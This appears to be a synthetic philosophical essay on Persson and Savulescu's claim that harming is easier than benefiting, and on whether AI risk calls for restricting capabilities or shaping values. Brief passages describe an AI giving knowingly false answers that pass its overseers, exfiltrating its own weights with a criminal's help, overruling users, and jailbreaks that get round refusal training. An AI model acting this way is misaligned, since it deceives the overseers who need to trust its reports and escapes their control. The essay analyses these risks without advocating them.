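# Persson and Savulescu's harm–benefit asymmetry and the choice between restricting AI capabilities and shaping AI values

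## The claim that harm is easier than benefit, and the two remedies

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that human beings have more destructive power than their moral character equips them to handle. They start from the harm–benefit asymmetry, the claim that causing great harm is much easier than producing a benefit of the same size. If this is true, cheap and powerful technology is dangerous even when almost everyone means well, because a few people who mean harm can do more damage than everyone else can repair.

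This claim seems relevant to a choice facing AI developers and governments. They can limit what AI systems can do and who may use them, or they can try to give the systems values that lead them to avoid harm and refuse to help cause it. Developers already do some of both. But Persson and Savulescu were writing about people, and their proposed remedy was to improve people. The implications of their premise for AI depend on how the original argument works.

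### The argument in five steps

The argument appeared in a 2008 article whose main target was cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other means to make people think better. Cleverer people would speed up science, the two philosophers reasoned, and faster science would put worse weapons into more hands. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their own summary in full before attacking it. In outline:

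1. Causing great harm is comparatively easy, "much easier than to benefit to the same extent".
2. As science advances, small groups and even single individuals become increasingly able to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would hasten this.
3. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of humanity is immoral enough to want to use such weapons. A population as large as the Earth's will still contain some such people, "unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced".
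4. Moral enhancement on the scale needed to rule out such an attack is "not sufficiently possible at present", and is unlikely to become possible soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", since it makes the misuse of ever more effective weapons likelier. Cognitive enhancement adds to the badness until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

Step 3 rests on arithmetic, since one person in a hundred million comes to eighty people in a population of eight billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this malicious minority the "apocalyptic residual". Step 1 is meant to answer the objection that the well-meaning majority will use the same technology to protect everyone. If protecting were as easy as destroying, billions of defenders could stop eighty attackers. Harris thinks step 1 is plainly false and offers vaccines and foiled bombings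 as counterexamples.

The "unless" clause of step 3 states the need for moral enhancement, and step 4 states only that this remedy is not available. In brackets after the "unless" clause, Persson and Savulescu consider two other remedies, a drastic cut in population and mass genetic screening. They dismiss both because they see no morally acceptable way of carrying them out effectively enough. All three remedies change who is in the population or what those people want. Persson and Savulescu do not list keeping dangerous tools away from people, even as an option to reject.

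The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Harris took it as a recommendation to pause cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement had been perfected. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) protested that they meant the qualifier "in one respect" literally, and that they had expressly left open whether the good of scientific progress outweighs the bad. They did acknowledge that in other work they had speculated, more strongly, that technology has done more harm than good since about the middle of the twentieth century, and will continue to do so as long as people cannot handle its most destructive products responsibly.

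Persson and Savulescu had in mind products capable of Ultimate Harm, their term for an act or event that makes worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. A superpower that used its nuclear arsenal to exterminate all sentient life would cause it. Ultimate Harm is far worse than the harm to "millions" in step 2. An engineered epidemic that killed fifty million people would be among the worst events in history but still fall well short of Ultimate Harm, so evidence that small groups can cause such an epidemic is not evidence that they can cause Ultimate Harm. Persson and Savulescu move between the two rather freely. In the 2011 article they predict that many more people, "perhaps millions", will this century acquire the power to destroy life on Earth, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. The five steps do not establish this forecast about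 technology.

### What Persson and Savulescu recommended

Moral enhancement means improving people's moral motives, by education or by biomedical means. Persson and Savulescu take the central moral dispositions to be altruism and a sense of justice. They believe both have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic treatment could in principle strengthen them. They think teaching alone will probably not be enough, because people often know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They point to how little moral behaviour has improved since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how much technology has.

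The proposal was always more a research programme than a plan. In *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), Persson and Savulescu want biomedical means alongside traditional ones "should this turn out to be possible". Their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future* has only one chapter on the subject and names few concrete methods, a weakness Sotala noted in *Book review*. In the 2011 reply they concede that the techniques will take time to develop, "quite possibly too much time".

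Persson and Savulescu did not propose restricting technology. They saw "almost no chance of turning the clock back on our destructive power", which left only the hope of controlling how people use it. They thought moral enhancement would improve the odds, but finding the means would take further science. So they wanted research to continue, sped up by cognitive enhancement if necessary, with part of it directed towards improving people's motives. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they kept this position but put more weight on harm that people cause by mistake or as a side effect of pursuing their own interests. They therefore added that cognitive enhancement may also be necessary to help people better foresee the consequences of their actions.

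The remark about the clock counts against relying on restriction only for some technologies. It concerns powers that already exist, such as warheads in silos and published knowledge of pathogens. It is a much weaker objection to a decision not to build an ability that nobody has yet, or not to release one that only a single company has.

Persson and Savulescu were less troubled by restrictions on people. According to Sotala, their 2012 book argues that citizens should be ready to give up privacy so that the state can stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. They have also defended a thought experiment, the God Machine, which *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) describes as a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any to commit atrocious acts. They argue that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it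 takes away.

The God Machine is a different sort of remedy from moral enhancement. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* discusses a definition by the philosopher Thomas Douglas, on which an intervention counts as moral enhancement only if one can reasonably expect it to give the person better motives. Someone whose actions a machine blocks may keep every immoral motive but be unable to act on it. Restricting AI capabilities differs from shaping AI values in the same way, except that an AI system can be either the dangerous instrument or the agent whose motives need improving.

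### The two remedies applied to AI

Persson and Savulescu only name AI in a list of dangerous technologies, so applying their argument to it extends the premise. The extension usually relies on step 2. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats technology as an amplifier of intentions and gives rough figures for how many people one person could harm: five with a rock, a hundred with a bomb, 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945, and almost five billion with one today if a nuclear winter followed. A single person misusing a sufficiently transformative AI might endanger everyone. The figures are illustrations, and the nuclear ones fit step 2 badly. It took a state to build the bomb of 1945, and no private individual could have obtained one. Nuclear weapons are more destructive than the earlier weapons in the series but harder for an individual to get. Step 2 requires technology to become both more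 destructive and easier to access, and whether AI does both is an empirical question.

A rifle or a virus has no dispositions, so the only ways to make it safer are to change what it can do, keep it from people, or improve the people. An AI system can refuse a request, which makes the second remedy, shaping its values, possible.

Capability restriction, the remedy closer to ordinary arms control, means limiting what AI systems can do at all or limiting who may use their dangerous abilities. These two approaches differ greatly in practice. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more lethal cannot pass that knowledge to a customer or to a thief who copies its parameters. If the model has the ability but only selected users can access it, safety depends on the vetting, the security around the model, and the selected users themselves.

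*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a technical plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, includes both forms. Under the plan, showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities is enough to argue that it is safe from misuse. If a model has such abilities, Shah and colleagues would ideally remove them after training, a technique known as unlearning, but they reported that this had "so far remained elusive technically" and might also damage useful abilities. They therefore also plan to limit dangerous models to vetted users and approved uses, and to guard the models against theft.

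Value-shaping means training an AI system to be disposed to avoid harm and to refuse to help cause it. The clearest example is refusal training, in which developers teach a finished model to decline harmful requests. Shah and colleagues group it with unlearning and vetting, because all three keep dangerous abilities from people with bad intentions. That grouping is useful to an engineer who wants several layers of defence, but it obscures a difference that matters for the choice between remedies. After refusal training, the model still has the dangerous ability. Anyone who gets round the disposition, by clever prompting (a "jailbreak") or by retraining the model, can use that ability in full.

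Value-shaping also raises the question of whose values the system should act on. A user-aligned AI system does what its user or operator wants, while a morally aligned one acts on good values even when its user wants otherwise. People often say "aligned" without specifying which they mean, but the difference matters for the malicious minority, because a perfectly user-aligned system would help a poisoner and a morally aligned one would refuse.

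*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the point schematically. A user's effective capability with AI assistance is

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X),$$

where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do alone, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the system can do, and $X$ is the outside access available to the assisted process. Nobody has calibrated the function, and assistance does not always help. To show that it does, one has to compare the assisted user with a stated baseline, and the improvement over that baseline is what researchers call uplift. The formula is still useful for locating the remedies. A missing ability lowers $C_{\text{AI}}$ for every user. Access restriction leaves it high and keeps most users from drawing on it. Moral alignment makes the help conditional on what the user is trying to do, and user alignment imposes no such condition.

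Moral alignment looks like the closest thing in AI to what Persson and Savulescu wanted for people, but it is not the same as safety. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D'Alessandro examines the hope that AI systems with suitable ethical rules will be unlikely to harm people seriously, and finds the connection weaker than it looks. *Safe AI and moral AI* likewise distinguishes AI that follows well-chosen ethical norms from AI that does not unduly endanger humans, and holds that avoiding large-scale harm should take precedence where the two conflict.

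In their 2024 article, Persson and Savulescu consider futures in which civilisation collapses or recovers only into scarcity and renewed conflict, and find it reasonable to think that painless extinction beforehand would be better. They present this as a judgement about outcomes, and then look for less drastic ways to avoid catastrophe. An AI system that shared the judgement, became convinced that such a future was coming and had the means to act would be extremely dangerous, even though it might be following its ethics faithfully.

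### Misuse and misalignment

The malicious minority is a problem of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. The system may be following instructions correctly. In misalignment, an AI system acts against what its developers or users intend. Shah and colleagues describe a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, and the answers survive the scrutiny of its human overseers. No human in that example wants to cause harm.

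The categories can overlap. Shah and colleagues mention that a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its parameters out of the developer's control. The categories also don't cover every source of harm. Harris objected in 2010 that incompetent people may be as dangerous as wicked ones, and an AI system can likewise cause damage when neither it nor its user has bad intentions.

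The five-step argument concerns misuse, but a remedy for misuse can also change the risk of misalignment. If a system lacks a dangerous ability, neither a malicious user nor a misaligned system can use it. Vetting users does not stop the system itself from turning a dangerous ability against them. Moral alignment requires a system that will sometimes overrule the person giving it orders. This is useful against a terrorist, but the system could also overrule someone because it has misjudged the situation.

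The harm–benefit asymmetry at first seems to favour restriction. If one attacker who succeeds once can outweigh a great deal of good, it seems safer to ensure that no one has an ability than to rely on the good character of the people or AIs that have it. Harris had already found a similar gap in the original remedy, moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu wrote that it would have to extend "to all of us", but claimed only that it could reduce malevolence, even though by their own account a very few malevolent people were enough for disaster.

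Shaping values is more feasible for AI than for humanity, because a developer can train one model and run millions of copies with the same dispositions, whereas nobody can give billions of separate people better motives. This advantage lasts only as long as no one with bad intentions gets hold of a copy and trains the dispositions away, and access restriction fails in much the same circumstances. Persson and Savulescu's premise does not establish how hard such tampering is, how much a capable model adds to what an attacker could do anyway, or how much protection defenders would lose if the model lacked the relevant capability. It remains an open question whether the premise itself favours one remedy or the choice depends on facts like these.

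## Philosophical argument: is it easier to harm than to benefit?

The premise that harming is easier than benefiting can mean that chances to harm come up more often than chances to help, that a harmful act takes less skill or effort, or that one harmful act makes a bigger difference than one helpful act. Persson and Savulescu argue for all three, sometimes within a paragraph, and some of their arguments are better than others. Harris thinks none of the arguments works, and that people accept the premise because it is a dramatic cliché. He also objects that moral enhancement would threaten freedom, but that objection is irrelevant to whether harming is easier than benefiting.

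### What counts as a benefit

Persson and Savulescu define benefiting people as making them better off than they would be without the act, and harming them as making them worse off. A driver who passes a crowd without swerving into it therefore does not benefit anyone in it. If not harming people counted as benefiting them, harming would not be easier than benefiting, because not killing people is even easier than killing them.

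Persson and Savulescu have a reason for this definition that is independent of their conclusion. Many people accept the act–omission doctrine, which holds roughly that harming is morally worse than failing to benefit. If not harming someone were a way of benefiting them, failing to benefit could consist in failing not to harm, which is just harming. The doctrine would then imply that harming can be worse than harming. One may reject the doctrine, but it is not a contradiction, so a definition that makes it one must be mistaken.

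The asymmetry does not depend on a version of this doctrine, although Harris charged that it does and was sure that Savulescu, at least, rejects the doctrine. Even if someone who lets a child drown is as much to blame as someone who drowns her, people who drown nobody do not thereby benefit anyone. But a guard who stops a killer does benefit the intended victims, since they would have died without him. Harris's best examples are cases of protection like this one, and the definition counts them as benefits.

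### How often the chance comes up

The 2008 article used the example of the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech, in which Seung-Hui Cho killed 32 people within minutes. Persson and Savulescu wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris called this "manifestly absurd". Someone who notices a fire in a school and raises the alarm may save more people than that. In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit, saw smoke rising from another passenger's seat and jumped on the man, who was trying to set off explosives strapped to his leg. The plane was carrying 290 people.

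Persson and Savulescu answered that most of their readers have access to a car and live in densely populated places, so on any day they could kill a number of people by driving into a crowd. Very few of them have a daily chance to save as many, and most have never had one. A person can save many lives only if those lives are already in danger and the person is in a position to remove the danger. Schuringa could save a planeload of people only because somebody else had brought a bomb on board.

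Persson and Savulescu are plainly right that opportunities to do harm are more frequent than opportunities to do comparable good. Harris's cases do not refute this, since nobody had denied that such rescues happen. But the claim concerns only what people could do if they wanted to, and hardly any of the millions of drivers who pass crowds every day drive into them.

Charity is a more awkward case for Persson and Savulescu. They accept that most of their readers could fairly easily save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. They also estimate that most people could single-handedly kill only a two-digit number of people in everyday circumstances. So by their own figures, a well-off person can save more than ten times as many people as she can kill.

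They reply that donors owe this power to special circumstances, namely huge global inequality and the many good-natured people who built the aid agencies, and so cannot claim all the credit. They also think the comparison is unfair, because pilots, doctors and chefs could each kill hundreds of people if laws and security measures did not keep them from abusing their positions. In their view, a fair comparison would imagine a world without those restraints, in which "harm" agencies offered killing as cheaply as aid agencies offer rescue.

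Nobody lives in that world, though harm would no doubt be very easy there. What people can do depends on which institutions exist, and societies have built aid agencies and outlawed agencies that would do harm. If this is why a donor can save more people than she can kill, then people partly create the balance between harm and benefit, and can shift it with laws and safeguards. The point about credit does not help either, because the driver did not build the car or the road, or assemble the crowd.

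Persson and Savulescu also find traces of the asymmetry in morality. All human societies, they say, strongly forbid killing and harming members of the group, while their rules about benefiting others are fewer and weaker. *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), a short article drawn from their book, attributes several other traits to the asymmetry, including people's tendency to guard against a loss more eagerly than they seek an equal gain. These rules and traits are reasonable evidence about life in small groups with simple tools, where Persson and Savulescu think the attitudes evolved, but much weaker evidence about vaccines, aid budgets or engineered viruses.

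### Necessary conditions

Persson and Savulescu rely most on an argument about how complicated things work. A human life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it. They compare it to a house of cards, which stands only while "all or most" of the cards are in place and collapses if one is removed. In 2024 they extended the point to ecosystems and other well-functioning systems.

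A small calculation shows what the argument can do. Suppose a system has 100 parts and needs every one of them, and each part works with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The chance that the whole system works is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366.$$

A saboteur who removes one part cuts the system's chance of working from 0.366 to zero. A caretaker who makes one part perfectly reliable raises it to $0.99^{99} \approx 0.370$, a gain of less than 0.004. The sabotage therefore changes the chance 99 times as much as the repair. To raise the chance to 99 per cent, the caretaker would have to make each of the 100 parts about 99.99 per cent reliable.

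That looks like a complete vindication of the house of cards. However, the factor of 99 does not come from the number of parts, or even from the system's needing all of them. Take any system whose parts fail independently, and pick one part that works with probability $p$. Let $H_1$ be the chance that the system works if this part is certain to work, and $H_0$ the chance if it is certain to fail. The system's present chance of working is $pH_1 + (1-p)H_0$. Subtracting gives

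$$\text{loss from removing the part} = p\,(H_1 - H_0),$$

$$\text{gain from securing the part} = (1-p)\,(H_1 - H_0),$$

and the ratio of loss to gain is $p/(1-p)$, whatever the system looks like. With $p = 0.99$ the ratio is 99. With $p = 0.5$ it is 1, and harm and benefit are equal. With $p = 0.01$ the caretaker's act makes 99 times as much difference as the saboteur's.

So the asymmetry arises because the parts already work. When things are in good order, there is much to lose and little left to gain, but when they are about to fail, someone who can prevent the failure can do a great deal of good. This explains both sides of the disagreement over Flight 253. Once the bomber had begun to light his device, the plane on which 290 lives depended was very likely to fail, and a single passenger could do enormous good. On an ordinary flight, the same passenger can add almost nothing to the plane's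 safety.

A toy model in Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-run future, shows that a good outcome can be fragile without an asymmetry between harm and benefit of the kind that Persson and Savulescu need. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. One bad factor can ruin an otherwise excellent result: the six values 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. With five factors, the expected value of the future is only about 0.03, and only a quarter of futures score above 0.034. Setting one factor to 0 reduces the expected value to 0, while setting it to 1 doubles the expected value. The loss and the gain are the same size because each factor averages 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1.

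The structure of a system does determine how much depends on any one part. Suppose each of the 100 parts has an equally reliable spare. The system then works about 99 per cent of the time, and a saboteur who removes a single item lowers that by about one percentage point, whereas without spares he would have stopped the system entirely. The ratio of harm to benefit is still 99, but both are much smaller. To stop the system, he now has to remove both copies of the same part. Bodies and societies have many similar safeguards. People have two kidneys, wounds heal, and cities bring in food by more than one road. Persson and Savulescu partly allow for this when they write "all or most", though the difference between "all" and "most" is large.

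The calculation also compares only the size of two acts, not the effort they take, and an essential part may be very hard to reach. However, a saboteur can look for the weakest part, while a caretaker has to think about all of them. The number of parts matters here because more parts usually mean more places to look. But this is an advantage of attackers over defenders, which is not quite the same as an advantage of harm over benefit.

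### Credit for a life saved

Persson and Savulescu argue that even if saving a life were as easy as taking one, people would not necessarily be able to do as much good by saving lives as harm by taking them. Killing someone is enough to deprive her of all the good the rest of her life would have held, but saving her is not enough to give her that good, because she will also need food, health and no further accidents. Her rescuer provides only one of the countless conditions for that good, and so cannot claim credit for all of it.

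This is the weakest of their arguments, and their own definition of benefit undermines it. Suppose a woman has forty good years ahead of her. If someone kills her, she loses forty years compared with what would have happened otherwise. If she is drowning and someone rescues her, she gains forty years by the same comparison. The two acts make an equally large difference. The forty years also depend on food and luck, but they do so in both cases, and nobody blames a killer less because his victim would have needed food to live those years.

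Some division of credit does make sense when adding up the benefits of several rescues. If the woman needs rescuing on ten different days, and each rescuer takes credit for about forty years, the total comes to four hundred years for a life that contained forty. But this overcounting is a problem only for totals, and it gives no reason to think that a single rescue does less good than a single killing does harm.

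### Irreversibility and the doomsday machine

In their 2024 article, Persson and Savulescu base a separate argument on the claim that death is permanent but the benefits of a rescue are not. A good life needs constant upkeep, such as food, shelter and medicine, and will turn bad if everyone stops providing it. But if someone painlessly kills the person living it, the loss lasts without further effort. Persson and Savulescu also quote the philosopher William MacAskill, who makes a related point about existing things in general. People who preserve something can change their minds later, but people who destroy it can never get it back.

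MacAskill's version is better because it holds even when the harm and the benefit are equal in size. If nobody is sure whether something is worth keeping, keeping it leaves the choice open. That is a good reason to be more careful with irreversible acts than with reversible ones. The argument does not cover all harms, since people can rebuild houses and restore data from copies, and a few benefits are practically permanent.

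Harris tested the argument on the largest possible case. He argued that if a mad or bad individual can destroy the world instantly with a doomsday machine, a good consequentialist can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu agreed that this would save the world but denied that it would do as much good as the machine would do harm. The machine would make worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever, whereas killing its owner would not ensure that such life continued forever, because another madman or an asteroid might threaten it the next day. They argued that no human being could provide such an "ultimate benefit", and thought Harris had conceded this when he wrote that nobody can ensure safety.

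The reply compares a certain loss with an uncertain gain, which makes the loss look larger than it is. The machine would destroy the same future that the consequentialist preserves, which is the one the world could actually expect, with its other madmen and asteroids included. If later dangers reduce the value of saving that future, they reduce the harm of destroying it by the same amount, so Harris is right that the harm and the benefit are equal.

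He is wrong if he thinks this settles the matter. Somebody has to stop every such person every time, while the owner of a working machine needs to succeed only once. The rescuer also has to find out who the owner is and reach him before he acts. The owner would keep these practical advantages even if everyone agreed that saving the world is exactly as good as destroying it is bad.

Both directions of the argument also assume that life is worth living, as Persson and Savulescu acknowledge. Where life is worse than non-existence, they say, killing a person would benefit him more than saving him would harm him, which is why they think euthanasia can be a benefit. In 2024 they applied the same reasoning to a whole world, concluding that if it were hellish, painlessly extinguishing all sentient life might produce a great amount of good in a single act. Destruction is easy whether it harms or benefits,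 and it makes harm easy only because there is usually something good to destroy.

### The smallpox comparison

Vaccination is Harris's strongest counterexample, because it doesn't depend on rare luck. Authorities can vote funds for medicines in minutes, and a nurse can give 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps in about the time Cho took to kill 32 people. Developing the vaccine took much longer, but so did developing the semi-automatic handgun. A permanent preventive measure also keeps saving people every year. Harris cites an estimate that smallpox killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, far more than the world wars combined, and thinks the World Health Organization's (WHO) eradication campaign must save at least as many people as the disease had killed.

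Persson and Savulescu answer by comparing how long it takes to save lives and to end them. The WHO campaign against smallpox ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. The disease had killed 300 million people over the century, so on "a rough, generous estimate" the campaign took ten years to save 300 million lives. A concerted effort to take the virus from Russian or American stores and release it, perhaps in a modified form, in every major airport would kill at least as many people much more quickly.

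The figure of 300 million lives saved makes sense only as the deaths avoided over roughly a century after the campaign, which ran from 1967 to 1977. Three hundred million deaths in a century is an average of three million a year. At that rate, the avoided deaths between 1977 and 2026 come to nearly 150 million, and the total would pass 300 million around 2077. It would keep rising after that, with no further work beyond keeping the remaining stocks safe. Persson and Savulescu's estimate therefore counts the lives saved since the campaign and some that it has yet to save, but it covers only a hundred years, and Harris's point was that the benefit does not stop.

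Three million a year is not a reliable guide to what would have happened without the campaign. Many countries had already eliminated the disease through vaccination by 1967 and would have kept it out, but the world's population has more than doubled since then. The true number could be well above or below 150 million so far. Even so, it is hard to find an estimate that makes the benefit small compared with the harm. The harm is a guess about an epidemic that has never happened, and it would require someone to steal the virus from one of two state laboratories and carry it to airports all over the world. That would be far harder than driving a car into a crowd, which an ordinary driver could do.

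Persson and Savulescu make a stronger case that harming takes less time and knowledge than benefiting. They note that colonial settlers spread smallpox with infected blankets, while protecting people from it took medical research. Smallpox and cowpox, the first vaccine, both occurred naturally, but someone had to discover that cowpox gave protection. Harris's remark about handguns shows that the advantage of harming varies from weapon to weapon, since handguns have to be designed and manufactured.

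Persson and Savulescu also argue that even if protecting people from smallpox were exactly as easy as infecting them, it would follow only that saving people from this disease is as easy as killing them with it. A killer could use something else, such as Ebola, which they describe as lethal in 90 per cent of cases, or weapons-grade plutonium. These examples are uneven. The Ebola vaccine they knew of worked in monkeys and only within half an hour of exposure, and regulators have since licensed one that people can take in advance. The plutonium example assumes a terrorist who already has the plutonium, and it moves from atomic bombs to "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material and would kill far fewer people.

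The reasoning behind the examples is sound, however. An attacker can choose a means for which there is no defence, and a defender who has dealt with one means has not dealt with the others. But this freedom to choose is an advantage only over someone who is trying to block the attack. People who want to do good can also choose, and need not work on the hardest threats. They can vaccinate against measles, or give money to the charities that save 1,350 lives. The reasoning therefore supports the claim that attack is easier than defence against all attacks, but does not show that killing is easier than saving lives by the cheapest means available.

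### Motives, side effects and mistakes

The greater ease of doing harm would matter less if people rarely wanted to do it. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill bases his optimism on an asymmetry in people's motives that favors good outcomes. People sometimes produce good things because they are good, but, as Persson and Savulescu quote him, they "rarely produce bad things just because they are bad". Even the worst atrocities have typically been a means to something else or a side effect of pursuing it. A sadist, for example, may be trying to keep power or signal status. MacAskill infers that the best kind of future, which he calls eutopia, is much more likely than the worst, anti-eutopia, because some people will aim for eutopia and almost nobody will aim for the worst.

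Economists have tested something close to the premise with the "joy of destruction" game, in which players can pay to destroy an anonymous partner's money for no gain in the game. In *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, about one in ten of 172 participants did it. The experimenters first put participants in a positive, negative or neutral mood, which made no significant difference. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) made the harm free, hid it from the victim, and gave people repeated chances to do it. Most people behaved consistently, and most either avoided spite altogether or did the greatest harm the game allowed.

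So the willingness to destroy is not very rare, at least when only a few coins are at stake. It is less clear whether players want to do harm for its own sake. The review *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports that players destroy more in Namibia than in Ukraine, and more in the dry parts of Namibia than in the wetter ones. People who live with scarcity may bring a habit of competition into the laboratory, which would fit MacAskill's view that people do harm for the sake of something else. None of these games measures the wish to kill, so their percentages can't be used to estimate the size of the malicious minority.

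Persson and Savulescu grant the motivational asymmetry but deny that it supports optimism. People favour themselves and those close to them, and since harming is easy, they will often harm others as a means to some smaller benefit or as a side effect of getting it. A government might use nuclear or biological weapons to gain power or wealth without wanting anyone's death for its own sake. People will also do harm by mistake, and if there are many more ways for things to go badly than well, an accident will probably make things worse. Accidents are especially likely with advanced technology and with the combined actions of huge numbers of people. Some futures full of misery could therefore come about without anyone intending them.

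They add, and MacAskill accepts, that the worst experiences are worse than the best ones are good. Almost no one would accept the worst torture in exchange for the greatest pleasure. A mistake that causes intense suffering therefore has no equally large benefit as its counterpart. This asymmetry lies in the experiences themselves, so it would hold even if harming and benefiting took the same effort.

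The reply succeeds against MacAskill's inference. Bad outcomes may be likely even if few people aim at the worst one, and anti-eutopia is the wrong thing to worry about because a future can be dreadful without being the worst possible. The reply also answers the objection to the five-step argument that few people love evil. People who would kill a million others for a cause or for revenge are dangerous enough, and MacAskill's premise allows for any number of them.

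The reply is much less successful as an argument that the future will probably be bad. Random interference with a working system usually damages it, but the side effects of human action are not random. A baker who cares only about money still feeds the neighbourhood. Courts sometimes make polluters pay, and people tend to drop practices whose bad effects they notice and copy those that work. Persson and Savulescu do not estimate how often self-interest harms bystanders and how often it helps them, and we cannot infer this from the ease of causing harm. Their argument is more convincing for effects that nobody notices until it is too late, or that fall on people far away.

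MacAskill himself has limited confidence in good motives. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he co-wrote, concludes that most people probably will not come to pursue the good for its own sake, even with much more wealth and better advice. It gives the example of billionaires, who donate about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes might be expected to earn. In his 2022 book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 per cent of the value of the best achievable future, and he now says 5 to 10 per cent. Both estimates are positive, so he still expects the outcome to be better than extinction. He disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about whether people who mostly look after themselves will leave the world better or worse, and neither side has the evidence to settle it.

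### How much of the premise survives

The defensible claim is about single acts. When an ordinary person acts alone in a place that already functions well, the most harm they can do with one act is usually greater than the most good, and they get more chances to do harm. These conditions matter because a rescuer in a place close to collapse may be able to do more good than harm with one act, and a donor whose money passes through an efficient institution is not really acting alone.

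This asymmetry does not imply that people do more harm than good in total, because the total depends on the number of acts of each kind as well as their size. If one act in a thousand is harmful, and it does 99 times as much harm as a helpful act does good, the total good is still about ten times the total harm. Something like this must have been true for most of history, or very many people could not have built up the well-functioning systems that a saboteur can break.

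Adding up benefits and harms is reassuring only if the harms are small enough for the world to carry on afterwards. A single act of Ultimate Harm would leave no later benefits to offset it, and no earlier surplus of good could make up for it. A long record of more good than harm is weak evidence about a kind of event that can happen only once. The objections don't answer this part of the original worry, which depends on whether small groups can in fact cause Ultimate Harm.

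The surviving claim also does not imply that every technology favours attackers. In *Unfit for the future*, Savulescu and Persson assert that science has increased the power to harm more than the power to benefit. In their 2024 article, they go further and say that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no instrument capable of a comparable amount of good. Their own smallpox figures make this hard to accept, at least for the harm that such weapons have done so far. It may be true of the harm that a full nuclear war could do, but that would still be a claim about particular weapons, not a law about tools in general.

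A new tool can make an essential part easier to break, but it can also make spares cheaper, repairs quicker or sabotage easier to spot. A software company that finds a flaw can fix it on millions of machines with one update, which protects on a larger scale than any driver can do harm. An attacker who finds the flaw first can reach the same machines until the update arrives. Whether a given technology helps attackers or defenders more is called the offence–defence balance, and researchers have to measure it case by case.

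## Simple models of a small malicious minority

Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on there being a few dangerous people in a very large population. The danger they pose depends on how many there are, how many of them can obtain a sufficiently destructive technology, and how often an attempt succeeds. Nobody knows these numbers well, but simple models can still show how far the danger would fall if one of the numbers changed, and so which remedies could make a large difference.

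### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. They cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

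Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. The police could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries. Eventually nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

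The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. A few people, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The death of 15 per cent of today's population, about 1.2 billion people, would be far worse than any past war or epidemic but well short of Ultimate Harm.

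The malicious minority matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. A more destructive attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use the year to make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Attackers would not have to work together. Hundreds of people who each destroyed one city with a homemade hydrogen bomb could devastate civilisation, even though one such person could not.

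In his other types, no one has to want destruction for its own sake. States may have strong incentives to strike first (Type-2a), millions of people may each do a little damage for private gain (Type-2b), or a new technology may carry a hidden risk of accident (Type-0).

### Giving up technologies, reordering them and changing people

Bostrom rejects stopping all technological development as unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is much more favourable to giving up particular lines of research. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for easier access to bomb material. His verdict on restriction therefore depends on how broad it is, and an AI developer that leaves one dangerous ability out of a model is restricting narrowly.

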